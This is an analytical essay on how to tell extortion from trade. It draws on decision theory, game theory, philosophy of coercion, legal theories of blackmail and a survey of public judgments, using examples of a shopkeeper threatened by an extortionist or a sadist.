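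Armstrong's last example is a photographer who sells an adulterous couple his pictures of them. This seems to be blackmail, but it is less clear if he was photographing someone else and the couple wandered into the shot, because he is then charging for the trouble of suppressing a picture he would have taken anyway. Alternatively, he may hang around places where lovers meet. Or perhaps he doesn't do so on purpose, but photographers who work elsewhere go out of business, so only photographers like him are left.

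Armstrong thinks settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. That is sensible for unions and managers who will deal with each other for years, but it doesn't help a shopkeeper much when dealing with a stranger.

### Four tests

People who can't agree on a default might find one by asking what the harmer would have done in different circumstances. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Armstrong, asked whether the harmer would bother if the target ignored such threats. If publishing the letters would hurt the man who holds them, he wouldn't publish them against someone who never responds, so his demand is extortion. For the man at the counter, the question is whether v is negative.

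Armstrong used the example of a carmaker to show that defaults are hard to pin down. The carmaker agrees to build a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the color, because black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, and nobody expects him to lose money on purpose. He then commits himself to painting the car green, which the buyer dislikes, unless she pays another £10. Kennaway thought the status quo was clearly a black car, since both sides could reasonably presume it. Yudkowsky's test gives the same answer without relying on what anyone presumed, because the carmaker wouldn't waste £149 on a buyer who took no notice.

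Fixed prices still cause trouble, because a seller who demands more than £10 would accept £9.50 from a buyer who ignored his demand. Armstrong gave a more extreme example, in which the owner of a trinket that can save a civilization won't sell it for less than 99.9 percent of everything the civilization has. Yudkowsky called this a problem of dividing the gains from trade. The buyers could commit to paying no more than 10 percent, and a seller who always makes the best of his situation would accept. Yudkowsky suspected that a rational agent would insist on something close to a fair split, but he left open whether this was the same problem as extortion.

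Another test is to consider what the harmer would do if he thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. This is the default, and his proposal is a threat if it leaves her worse off than the default would. The extortionist would stay at home, so he is making a threat. The contractor would take his other job and let the mud come, so he is making an offer.

Suppose a child is drowning in a pond, and a man on the bank asks a bystander for $1,000 to pull the child out. If he would have saved the child for nothing had he thought the bystander couldn't pay, he is an extortionist. If he would have let the child drown, he is a trader. The test correctly shows that refusing works only against the extortionist, but it is a bad guide to blame because it excuses the man who would let the child drown. It also gives a greedy man a reason to make himself callous, so that his threats count as offers.

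Nor is it clear what someone who can't respond to incentives would do. A Countess like that might not buy the sandal even at the shop's price, and then the Baron has taken nothing from her. The test also catches some ordinary business. Suppose a railway fits hard benches in third class so that people will pay for second. If it thought that nobody could respond to the discomfort, it would have no reason to make the benches hard, so every third-class passenger is the victim of a threat. (Some passengers may well feel that way about it.)

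*Factors of extortion scenarios* proposes a similar default, which is what the agent would have done if it were maximizing only its own utility. By that standard, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion, since a pure egoist wouldn't have helped.

Another test is whether the target gains from a reputation for refusing. If the shopkeeper is known never to pay, extortionists leave her alone and she saves 30. But contractors leave her alone too, so she loses 100 to the mud when she could have lost only 30. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the same contrast between giving in, which encourages other people to extort you, and a successful bargain, which makes them more likely to offer you trades that benefit both sides.

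But a customer can also gain from a reputation for refusing high prices, so here too extortion and hard bargaining differ only in degree. And if the state imprisons people only to deter them, a thief would gain from a reputation for ignoring the threat of prison, which makes the criminal law extortion from the thief's point of view. *Factors of extortion scenarios* classes such punishment as retaliation, meaning harm done in response to someone else's harmful or uncooperative act, and suggests that people accept retaliation because most of them are better off where it exists. That seems right, but it concerns what is good for the average person and doesn't address the thief's incentives.

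Armstrong accepts that his definition of extortion does not depend on fairness. He says in *extortion and trade negotiations* that one can extort fair treatment, and that many of the civil rights movement's boycotts might count as extortion, depending on what is taken as the default.

By the simplest test, a proposal is a threat if the target would prefer never to have met the person making it. The shopkeeper wishes the extortionist had never found her shop, but she is glad the contractor did. Robert Nozick's account of blackmail relies on a similar idea. The test applies to the proposal and whatever led up to it, not to their whole relationship. If a surgeon who once saved the shopkeeper's life now threatens to burn her shop, he is still threatening her, even though she is better off for having known him.

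### The man who enjoys blowing up cars

A man tells a woman to give him $10,000 or he will blow up her car. He enjoys blowing up cars and would happily do it even if nobody could pay him not to. Suppose the car is worth $20,000 to her and he will keep his word if she pays. Almost anyone would call this extortion, but three of the four tests can classify it as an offer.

| Test for a threat | Extortionist | Contractor | Baron with the sandal | Car bomber |
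|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wouldn't bother if she ignored threats | Threat | Offer | Threat | Offer |
| She would do better if he thought she couldn't respond to incentives | Threat | Offer | Unclear | Offer |
| She gains from a reputation for refusing | Threat | Offer | Threat | Depends on how he picks his victims |
| She would rather never have met him | Threat | Offer | Threat | Threat |

The bomber would destroy her car even if she ignored him, or if he thought she couldn't respond to incentives, so under the first two tests his demand counts as an offer to spare it. She would still rather never have met him. The tests are not a very good guide to what is criminal, since the Baron fails at least three of them by doing something legal.

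A reputation for refusing won't help the woman if the bomber already wants to blow up her car in particular. She would lose $20,000 when she might have lost only $10,000. But suppose that he has one bomb, that there are 100 cars in town, and that he would pick one at random if he had no hope of money. If he knows that she won't pay, she has at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing her car, for an average loss of at most $200. If he knows that she is the only owner who will pay, he will target her and she will lose $10,000. So a sadist can choose a victim for the same reasons as an extortionist, and her refusal may lead him to choose another car even though he will still want to blow something up.

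Yudkowsky's test misses this because it covers only whether the bomber would bother after she had refused. To see whether her reputation matters, we also have to ask whether he would have come to her at all.

### Extortion without a baseline

Game theory has a precise definition of extortion that needs no default. In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) study games in which, before anyone acts, the players commit one after another to rules such as "if you do this, I'll do that." They define an extortion as a set of commitments in which each player's commitment is the best available to him, given those already made. Here is one of their examples, with the row player's payoff first.

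| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, the column player does better by choosing left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses top and both get 2. But if the column player can first commit to answering top with right and bottom with left, the row player gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom. She then chooses bottom, and he gets 3.

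Harrenstein and colleagues give a method for finding the best commitment in a two-player game. The player who commits first picks the outcome he likes most and promises to do his part in it if the other player does hers. He threatens to answer anything else she does with the response that hurts her most. If she would still do better by defying him, he tries again with his next favorite outcome.

The recipe gives the man at the counter the same commitment whether he is an extortionist or a sadist. The extortionist's favorite outcome is to take the 30 and go home. He threatens to burn the shop if she refuses, and this is enough because she prefers losing 30 to losing 100. The sadist's favorite outcome is to take the money and burn the shop anyway, which gives him 50. But then she would lose 130 by paying and only 100 by refusing, so he settles for taking 30 and going home, and threatens to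 burn the shop if she refuses. The contractor has the same payoffs as the sadist, so he makes the same commitment too, but his "threat" is to go to his other job.

This makes the definition more precise than Armstrong's, but it doesn't help distinguish threats from offers, or extortionists from sadists. Harrenstein and colleagues assume that commitments are absolutely binding, so it makes no difference whether a player would enjoy carrying one out. Their theory is about how much a player can gain by committing, and it applies to a shop setting its prices as much as to a kidnapper. They prove, for example, that when two players can make conditional commitments, it never hurts to commit first.

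Extortion can't be recognized by its wastefulness either. Harrenstein and colleagues also prove that every game has an extortion whose outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. For example, when the shopkeeper pays and the extortionist goes home, the money has only changed hands.

### The master's proposal

Philosophers reached the baseline problem by asking when one person coerces another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that a robber and a drug company could both tell someone "your money or your life." It sorts such proposals by comparing the outcome the target would like less with the baseline. If a passerby keeps her wallet, the robber will hurt her, which is worse than what normally happens to people who keep their wallets, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent is making an offer, because customers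 who don't pay for a vacation normally don't get one.

In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". People can expect something because they predict it or because they are entitled to it, and Nozick devised a case in which what the person predicts differs from what he is entitled to. A slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does a certain thing for him.

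If the baseline is what the slave can predict, it includes a beating. Refusing leaves him no worse off than usual and agreeing leaves him better off, so the master has made an offer. If the baseline is what the master ought to do, it includes no beating, so refusing leaves the slave worse off and the master has made a threat. Most people would say the slave is coerced, which favors the moral baseline.

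Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the target prefers when the two diverge. The slave would presumably prefer to measure from a day without a beating, so the proposal is a threat. The philosopher Michael Gorr replied that if the target's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should also matter when the baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Gorr's rule would make coercers of an employer who fires people for shirking and an electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay, because workers would like their wages without working and customers would like free electricity.

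In *Coercion*, still the standard work, Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if the proposer says he will make the target worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. To coerce her, the threat must also leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. David Zimmerman instead asks how the target would have fared without the proposer's interference. In his example, a destitute person lives on an island where the only prospective employer pays a pittance and stops anyone from building boats to leave. The job is better than staying destitute on the island, but it may be much worse than the life the worker could have had on the mainland.

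Zimmerman's baseline resembles asking whether the target would rather never have met the harmer. It handles the slave case well, because a master who keeps a man captive and beats him can't count a day without a beating as a benefit to him. Other philosophers try to avoid baselines altogether. *Coercion* describes Grant Lamond's view that coercion involves an intention to set back the target's interests. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts that start from the target's changed situation "coercee-focused", whereas Lamond's starts from the coercer.

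The master's reason for the beatings matters too, and Nozick doesn't specify it. If the master beats the slave because he enjoys it, then, like the car bomber, he will carry on as usual if the slave refuses. But he may have started the beatings so that he could later demand something in exchange for stopping. A protection gang can do the same by smashing a shop's windows every week for a month and then offering to stop. By then the shopkeeper can expect more broken windows, so the offer looks like an improvement, even though she could have expected a month without damage before the gang started. The gang created the baseline that makes its offer look good, and it might not have smashed the windows if it had known she would never pay.

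These baselines conflict less once we separate the questions people use them to answer. To decide whether to accept, the slave needs to predict what his master will do if he accepts and if he refuses. He doesn't need to decide whether the proposal is a threat. To find out whether a policy of refusing would prevent harm, we need to start earlier, before the harmer has picked his target or done anything to create a bargaining position, and predict what he would do if he expected a refusal. To find out how much harm someone has done, we should ask, as Zimmerman does, how the target would have fared if that person had not interfered.

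We use the moral baseline to judge whether the master has wronged the slave and whether the slave's agreement should bind him. The answer is the same whether the master is a sadist or an extortionist. The slave may be wise to take the deal if he thinks his master will honor it, but the master is still threatening him, and the slave owes him no gratitude for a day without a beating.

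## Motive in the law and ethics of blackmail

"Pay me $10,000 or I'll tell your wife about your affair" is blackmail, a crime in every American state. Yet the speaker could lawfully tell the wife or ask the husband for $10,000. Katz (1993), in *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting*, adds that the speaker could also lawfully threaten to tell her, so long as he didn't ask for money. Lawyers call this the blackmail paradox because two lawful acts become a crime when combined.

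Blackmail doesn't have to involve a secret. Katz would also call it blackmail when a teacher demands $10,000 not to fail a student, and perhaps when someone demands money not to give your reckless 19-year-old daughter a motorcycle for Christmas.

Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, describes the puzzle as an exception to what he calls the threat principle. If you may do something, you may usually threaten to do it, and if you may not do it, you usually may not threaten it either. Nuclear deterrence might be an exception in one direction, since it may be permissible to threaten a strike that would be wrong to launch. Blackmail is an exception in the other direction. (Berman calls any threat to do something wrong "extortion", whatever the motive, which is broader than the usage here.)

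The puzzle can be legal, moral or both. Suppose a man has told a few close friends that he is gay, and an acquaintance who saw him leave a gay bar threatens to tell his coworkers. Berman expects most people to think that outing him would be lawful but wrong. If they are right, it is easy to explain why the threat is wrong, and the only puzzle is why the law punishes the threat but not the outing. Telling a wife about her husband's affair seems lawful and morally permissible, so threatening to tell her raises both puzzles.

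Gordon (1993), in *Truth and Consequences*, denies that there is a paradox in the strict sense, because being allowed to do something doesn't logically entail being allowed to threaten it. The threat and the disclosure also involve different people, since the blackmailer threatens the husband but would disclose to the wife. And the law often forbids people to take money for things they may freely do. Citizens may vote, for example, but may not sell their votes. Levy (2007), in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*, argues that the real conflict is between a strong intuition that blackmail should be a crime and some equally strong arguments for legalizing it. These points show that the law could consistently punish blackmail, but they don't give a reason to do so.

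### Three people with one secret

Suppose three colleagues know about the affair, and each asks the husband for $10,000 to keep quiet. The extortionist doesn't care whether the wife finds out, and he will tell her only if the husband refuses to pay. The sadist wants the husband to suffer and plans to tell his wife whether or not he pays. The moralist believes the wife ought to know and will tell her if he gets no money, but he would rather have the $10,000.

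All three colleagues could send the husband the same letter. The gain from telling the wife without being paid, v, is negative for the extortionist and positive for the other two, so it doesn't distinguish malice from conscience. American blackmail laws also give little weight to that difference. Many excuse people who are collecting what they are owed or making someone put a matter right, but none of the three is doing either. If the sadist had told the wife without sending the letter, he would have committed no crime.

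### What the threat reveals

Berman (1998), in *The Evidentiary Theory of Blackmail*, proposed that the threat matters because it is evidence of the blackmailer's motives. The argument, which Berman, in *Meta-Blackmail and the Evidentiary Theory*, later restated, goes roughly as follows:

1. Knowingly harming someone is wrong unless you do it for a good enough reason.
2. Telling the wife would harm the husband, and the blackmailer knows it.
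3. Some people would have a good reason to tell her, so telling her isn't always wrong.
4. Someone with a good reason would normally just tell her. An offer to keep quiet for money is evidence that the blackmailer has no such reason.
5. So if this blackmailer told her, he would probably be doing wrong.
6. Threatening to do wrong in order to get something from a person is coercion.
7. The state may punish people who use coercion to get other people's property.

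The theory implies that the sadist also does wrong if he tells the wife without asking for money. According to Levy's summary, Berman would leave such disclosures legal for two practical reasons: blackmail threats are much more likely than disclosures to come from bad motives, and a law against disclosing secrets with bad motives would be almost impossible to enforce.

Berman's theory fits the extortionist well. The wife's interests never gave him a reason to tell her. Once the husband has refused, the extortionist's only remaining reasons for telling her are to retaliate or to make his next victim take him seriously, and neither justifies the harm. If he wouldn't tell her after a refusal, he is bluffing, but he is still threatening to do something wrong.

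The theory also condemns the sadist. His request for money suggests that he isn't acting for the wife's sake, though it doesn't show whether he is greedy or cruel. His letter is also dishonest, because he will tell the wife even if the husband pays. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) argues that all blackmail combines a coercive proposal with a fraudulent agreement. This claim is easiest to accept when the blackmailer doesn't intend to keep quiet.

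The moralist is a harder case for Berman's theory. If the husband refuses, the moralist will tell the wife because he thinks she ought to know, which is a reason the third premise allows. The evidence in the fourth premise is therefore misleading in his case, and the theory seems to imply that he isn't coercing anyone. Berman's defenders could reply that someone who would keep quiet for $10,000 probably isn't moved much by her right to know, or that after a refusal he would be acting partly from resentment. This is often true of people who say they act on principle, but it needn't be true of all of them.

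If the husband does pay, the moralist wrongs the wife more clearly than he wrongs the husband. The legal scholar James Lindgren thinks all blackmail follows this pattern. In his view, the blackmailer bargains with someone else's chips, because he takes money to withhold something that matters to a third party.

Berman's first premise is also open to doubt, because people often do lawful things that hurt others for poor reasons. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* discusses an example from the philosopher James Shaw, in which a landlord ends a tenant's monthly lease because he is a little tired of having her in the building, though he knows that moving will be very difficult for her. If he may do this, Berman has to explain why exposing an affair requires a better reason than making someone leave her home.

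In *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, Westen (2012) thinks that some blackmail cases remain paradoxical. He thinks lawmakers criminalize them because of the intuition behind the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm that someone aims at as worse than harm that he merely foresees. By this intuition, a person who reasonably believes that he is inflicting the lesser evil is still culpable if his purpose is to inflict it. Westen thinks lawmakers who rely on the intuition in these cases are misapplying ideas about motive that are valid elsewhere.

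Sometimes the motive is obvious without any offer of silence. In one of Katz's examples, an actress named Mildred wants to keep her rival, Abigail, away from an audition. She mails Abigail's husband a letter about Abigail's affairs, timed to arrive during the audition, and then phones Abigail to tell her. Abigail stays home to intercept the letter. Mildred gets what a blackmailer would have wanted, but she never makes the offer of silence that Berman's theory relies on as evidence of motive.

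Some targets welcome the chance to pay. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* notes that Berman's theory probably wouldn't count a proposal to such a target as coercive, since it puts no pressure on him. Levy would make the deal illegal even if the target suggested it.

Berman evaluates a theory by going back and forth between judgments about particular cases and more general principles, so an awkward case counts against the theory without refuting it. The best theory may require us to give up some of our judgments about cases, perhaps including the one that the moralist blackmails the husband.

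### Paying for silence

Robert Nozick's account in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) concerns what the husband gets for his money. As Gordon explains it, an exchange is unproductive when the buyer would be better off if the seller had nothing to do with him, and no worse off if the exchange were impossible. She adds the condition, which Nozick only implies, that the buyer doesn't deserve the harm.

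The extortionist's deal is unproductive because the husband pays $10,000 to be where he would have been if the extortionist had never existed. If nobody could sell silence, an extortionist who looks for secrets only to sell his silence wouldn't have looked for this one. Gordon calls this the central case of blackmail, in which someone gets information only to gain an advantage over the victim and wants to publish it only as a means to that end. Economists object to the same case because the blackmailer spends time and money uncovering a secret only to conceal it again. Berman replies that this objection doesn't explain why the law should punish a blackmailer who learned the secret by accident.

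Now suppose that the sadist can bind himself to keep quiet. The husband would still be better off if the sadist had nothing to do with him. But if the exchange were impossible, the sadist would tell the wife, and the husband would be worse off. The exchange therefore isn't unproductive by Nozick's definition, and neither is one with the moralist, provided that he keeps his word. (If the sadist takes the money and tells her anyway, the husband has bought nothing.)

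This result is awkward because it gives a man who wants to ruin you a better claim to be selling you something than a man who doesn't care. The result seems more reasonable for a biographer who was going to publish a scandal anyway. He gives up earnings if he drops the book, and it isn't outrageous for him to ask for compensation. The sadist also gives something up by keeping quiet, but few people would think he deserves compensation for it. To treat them differently, we have to say that some reasons for wanting to disclose a secret don't count, and we can't work out which from Nozick's two comparisons.

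Gordon's own moral argument concerns the harm that the blackmailer intends. She thinks ordinary moral and legal ideas can show that he wrongs the person he threatens, without giving the wife any special right to the secret. In the central case, he has sought out the secret to use it against the husband, and it is useful to him only if the husband fears its exposure. A journalist who exposes the affair may know that it will hurt the husband, but she could want to publish the story even if it didn't hurt him.

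The sadist falls outside Gordon's central case because he wants to tell the wife for reasons of his own. That doesn't excuse him, since his goal is to make the husband suffer. The extortionist threatens that suffering to get money and would be content if it never happened.

### Threats that nobody carries out

If the husband pays the extortionist, the wife may never hear about the affair. The husband loses $10,000, but that loss can't be the whole objection to blackmail, since blackmail is usually a crime even if the target doesn't pay.

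Levy compares blackmail with menacing, harassment and stalking, which are crimes because they are likely to cause the victim especially great fear and anxiety, and are usually meant to. This explains why the threat alone is enough to make blackmail a crime. Disclosing the secret could be just as upsetting and just as malicious, but Levy thinks society tolerates disclosure because it values free speech more than freedom from emotional injury. Free speech doesn't protect the blackmailer in the same way, because he is selling his silence.

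Fear doesn't depend much on the blackmailer's real motive, so on Levy's account all three colleagues are wrong to send the same letter. But a friend who says, "I'm telling your wife on Friday," may frighten the husband just as badly without asking for anything. Levy could say that the friend is exercising his freedom of speech. In that case, the explanation of why blackmail is a crime must include the demand for money as well as fear.

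White, in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, starts with a threat that involves no secrets. Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or be sorry, and Brown stays away. Green hasn't hurt him and now never will. White objects that Green has made it Brown's job to ensure that she doesn't attack him. She ought not to attack him anyway, and he shouldn't have to arrange his life around preventing it.

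This explains why the size of the threatened harm isn't all that matters. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't finish his reports, but she may not threaten to slash his tires, even if he would much rather lose the tires than the job. A private investigator can refuse to look for stolen jewels unless the owner pays him $1,000, but a police detective can't, because finding them is already his duty.

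White thinks a threat can be wrong even if carrying it out would not be. He accepts that blackmail appears to be one example. Another is a writer who threatens to destroy the only copy of his own book unless a woman goes out with him. He is entitled to destroy the book, but he shouldn't make her responsible for saving his career. The extortionist likewise makes the husband responsible for stopping a disclosure that the extortionist has no interest in making. In the moralist's case, it is less clear who should be responsible for what. If he has a duty to tell the wife, he shouldn't make telling her depend on whether the husband pays.

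### What people punish

In *Competing Theories of Blackmail*, Robinson, Cahill and Bartels tested whether any of these theories matches what ordinary people think. They had 129 people read eleven short stories in which a man named Brian makes a demand of another man, Victor. The participants first answered questions about the facts that matter under each theory, such as whether Brian's main reason for carrying out his threat would be wrongful. They then rated whether Brian deserved any criminal liability, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely).

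Besides the theories of Berman, Katz and Lindgren, the study covered those of the legal scholars Joel Feinberg, Joseph Isenbergh and George Fletcher. Robinson and colleagues counted how often each theory agreed with the participants' average answer, leaving out one story on which they were too divided.

| Theory | When a threat is blackmail | Matches out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Berman | Carrying it out would be wrong, given his reasons | 9 |
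| Katz | The same, but only if he demands something substantial | 8 |
| Lindgren | He bargains with a third party's interests | 8 |
| Feinberg | The law should require or forbid what he threatens to do | 7 |
| Isenbergh | The secret is a crime or civil wrong, or he had no earlier dealings with the target | 7 |
| Fletcher | He could repeat a substantial demand | 6 |

Every theory was guaranteed two of those matches, because Robinson and colleagues used two of the stories to screen participants and excluded the 35 people who gave unexpected answers to either one. Only the other eight stories test the theories, and Berman's matched seven of them. The exclusions could have removed people who think blackmail should be legal, but only one person in the entire sample opposed liability in every story.

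The best evidence that motive matters comes from two stories in which Brian catches Victor cheating on the police academy exam. When Brian demands $500 for returning the cheat sheet, the average rating is 1.6 in favor of liability. When he instead tells Victor to withdraw his application, so that Victor can't benefit from cheating, the average is −1.1, against liability. In both stories, if Victor agrees, Brian breaks his promise to report cheaters, but he profits only in the first.

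The story Berman's theory got wrong is about malice. Brian, a banker, is in love with Victor's wife. Victor has missed several mortgage payments, and Brian's bosses have authorized him either to refinance the loan or to impose a large penalty. Brian demands the penalty, expecting that Victor won't be able to pay and will lose the house and then his wife. The participants thought Brian's main reason was wrongful, but about 51 percent opposed liability and 40 percent favored it. Many people apparently don't want to punish a man for using authority his employer gave him, even if he uses it out of malice.

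The story that divided people the most resembles the moralist's case. Brian is writing a biography of Victor, whom he admires, and finds something that would destroy Victor's reputation. He thinks it would be inappropriate to leave it out, but he offers to abandon the book for $4,000 to cover his expenses and the work he has done. About 49 percent favored liability, 35 percent opposed it and the rest were unsure. The moralist has a weaker case than Brian because he isn't asking to be compensated for any work.

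The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that many states have drawn on, matched all ten average answers. It excuses a person who believes the secret is true and wants only to make the target behave in a way reasonably related to it, such as by righting a wrong. This test depends on the blackmailer's purpose, but a court can judge much of that from the demand itself, without deciding how much he hates his target. The participants' average age was 25 and the study used only eleven stories, so it can't show exactly where most people would draw the line. It does suggest that they care whether a blackmailer is acting in good faith.

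### Malice and greed

The eleven stories don't allow a direct comparison of greed with malice. In one, Brian demands $1,000 for not reporting that Victor has killed a man, and the average rating is 2.5. In another, rated 1.5, Brian dislikes Victor and demands only $1 for not reporting a killing, because he could later use the payment as an admission of guilt. The size and purpose of the demand differ along with the motive, so the ratings don't show that people think greed is worse than malice.

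Malice probably does make the disclosure worse. The sadist tells the wife because it will hurt the husband, and no payment or apology would change what he wants. The extortionist would be just as happy if nobody got hurt. But greed can make the demand worse. Without the hope of money, the extortionist would have left the husband alone, so his demand creates the danger he offers to remove. The sadist was already dangerous, so if he can bind himself to silence, his demand for money gives the husband a way out he wouldn't otherwise have.

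The husband can't decide whether to pay by asking which blackmailer is worst. Suppose exposure would cost him $50,000. Paying $10,000 to a sadist who has bound himself to keep quiet if paid could save the husband $40,000, even if the sadist is the worst of the three. The same payment would be wasted on an extortionist who would never have bothered to tell his wife. The moralist may deserve the least blame, but paying him could be a mistake, since his conscience might later lead him to tell her anyway. If he does keep quiet, the husband may have spent his money well but wronged his wife, who still doesn't know about the affair.

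## When conceding is wise

The shopkeeper has to choose between losing 30 for certain and risking a loss of 100, and she may face the same choice with another man next month. She can leave it to courts and philosophers to judge what kind of wrong the man at her counter is doing.

### One encounter

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) models this choice as a simple game. The victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts her answer or punishes her.

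Let p be the chance that the man burns the stock if she refuses. Refusing costs her 100p on average, and paying costs her 30 if he then leaves the shop alone. She should pay when 100p is more than 30, so when p is above 30 percent. This break-even probability is Ellsberg's critical risk. If the man asked for 5, the critical risk would be 5 percent, and she should pay even if she were 90 percent sure he was bluffing. If he asked for 90, she should refuse unless she was more than 90 percent sure he would burn the stock.

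A harmer therefore doesn't have to convince her completely. He only has to get p above the critical risk, and Ellsberg lists four ways to do it. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make her unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or appear irrational. (Ellsberg adds that Hitler managed the last of these by being irrational.)

So far the calculation assumes that paying works. Let q be the chance that he burns the stock after she has paid. She should then pay only if p − q is above 0.3, because her money buys only a reduction in the chance of a fire. That reduction is zero for both the extortionist with no commitment, whose p and q are both zero, and the sadist with no bond, whose p and q are both one. She should therefore refuse both, even though the sadist will certainly burn her stock and the extortionist certainly won't. She should pay an extortionist who has hired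 an associate to penalize him for going home, or a sadist who has put up a bond, since in each case p is one and q is zero.

If the victim can't tell whether the man threatening her is a sadist or an extortionist, she has to estimate p from how likely she thinks each motive is. Suppose a sadist would carry out the threat if she refused, and an extortionist would leave without doing so. She should then pay if she thinks the chance that he is a sadist is more than 0.3.

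### The range of possible prices

When v, the value the harmer places on the fire, is below zero, she has nothing to fear from refusing unless he has committed himself to setting it. When v is between 0 and 100, he would set the fire even without a commitment, and any price from v to 100 leaves both of them at least as well off as the fire would, provided that the bargain holds. When v is above 100, no price is acceptable to both. For example, a man who values the fire at 120 wants at least 120 to give it up, and she would rather lose the stock than pay that.

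The same ranges appear in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023). Validators help to run the Ethereum blockchain and put up a deposit, part of which the network destroys ("slashes") if they misbehave. In one of the games, an attacker who has gained control of a validator can either force this loss or let the owner withdraw. If the owner refuses to pay, the attacker forces the loss only if he gains from it, so his threat is credible when his v is positive. If the owner deposits a ransom larger than v, the attacker gains more by letting the owner withdraw.

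The ransom goes through a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out an agreement automatically, so the owner can have confidence in the deal. The shopkeeper could do something similar by leaving 30 with a neighbor, who hands it over in the morning if the shop is still standing. The sadist would then choose between 30 and a fire worth 20 to him. She wouldn't need a bond from him as long as the payment exceeded his v.

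In the game's equilibrium, the attacker asks for the most that the owner is willing to pay and gets it. A sadist who knew the shopkeeper's losses and could make a single final demand would similarly ask for just under 100. Both would be better off than if the fire happened, but she would gain very little.

### When a threat is worth making

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* also considers the price from the harmer's side. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. Three ratios describe her position, and we can also calculate them for the men at the counter.

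| Ratio | Alice | Extortionist | Sadist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmer's gain if paid, divided by his loss from the harm | 2 | 3 | He has no loss |
| Target's loss from paying, divided by what paying saves her | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Target's loss from the harm, divided by the harmer's (the "threat ratio") | 20 | 10 | He has no loss |

The post's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if the harmer's ratio and the threat ratio are above 1 and the target's ratio is below 1. If any of these ratios favors the target, the threat is probably not worth making. During the Cold War, each superpower could have done the other enormous damage, but demanding money under threat of a nuclear strike would have made little sense because the other side could have struck back with its own nuclear weapons.

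The target's ratio is another way of expressing the critical risk. A ratio of 0.43 means that she loses 30 by paying and saves 70, which gives a critical risk of 0.3, and a ratio of 1 gives a critical risk of 0.5. The harmer also has a break-even probability. If the extortionist has committed himself to lighting the fire if the target refuses, he gains 30 when she pays and loses 10 when she doesn't, so his threat is worth making if the chance of payment is above one in four.

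The threat ratio is harder to justify. As Schelling pointed out, the harmer's own loss stops mattering once the target believes the threat. The ratio also compares two people's losses, which is easy when both are in dollars but has no fixed meaning when the threat is to publish someone's letters. It is still a reasonable sign of whether the target should believe the threat. If Alice's button also destroyed all of her own money, Bob would have good reason to doubt that she would press it.

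This framework was not designed for sadists. The threat ratio grows without limit as the harmer's own loss shrinks toward zero, and once he benefits from the harm, there is no loss to divide by. But one of the framework's defenses, a penalty for carrying out the harm, does work on a sadist. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is sure to press it after she presses hers, she stands to lose $2,500 instead of $500, and her threat ratio falls from 20 to 4.4. Such a penalty also lowers v. If the shopkeeper could make the fire 25 worse for the sadist, his v would fall from +20 to −5, and he would go home after a refusal, just as the extortionist does.

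### From one answer to a policy

Now suppose that many harmers might visit the shop and that they know how she treats people like them. A share s of them are sadists, and the rest are extortionists. The extortionists threaten her only if her policy is to pay. The sadists come whatever her policy is, ask for 30, and keep their word if they get it.

If she pays everyone, she loses 30 per harmer. If she refuses everyone, the extortionists stay away but the sadists burn her stock, so she loses 100s. If she could recognize sadists and paid only them, the extortionists would still stay away and she would lose 30s.

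| Policy | Average loss per harmer | If s is 0.1 | If s is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Refuse everyone | 100s | 10 | 50 |
| Pay only sadists, if motives are visible | 30s | 3 | 15 |
| Pay anyone who seems to be a sadist, if motives are hidden | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Refusing everyone is better than paying everyone when the share of sadists among harmers, s, is below 0.3. Paying only sadists is better than either, but it fails when motives are hidden, because every extortionist will then claim to be a sadist. At s = 0.5, a target who could tell the two apart would save 15 per harmer.

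Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe a similar pretense. A government faces a terrorist group that may be moderate or hardline. Moderates would settle for a small concession, while hardliners demand a large one and turn to violence if they don't get it. Since the government can't tell them apart, moderates have an incentive to pose as hardliners. If hardliners are rare enough, the government does better to offer the small concession, but only the moderates accept it, and the most violent members remain. These hardliners aren't sadists, since they lose something by using violence and would rather have the large concession. Harmers therefore have reason to exaggerate how large a concession they would need, as well as their motive.

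The shopkeeper's policy of refusal has an awkward feature. If it works perfectly, no extortionist ever comes in, so any man who does must be a sadist. When he asks for 30, she can be sure that the fire will follow a refusal, and paying him would save her 70. But if she pays men like him, extortionists will start coming in too. (How a rational agent could keep refusing in that position is a question for decision theory.)

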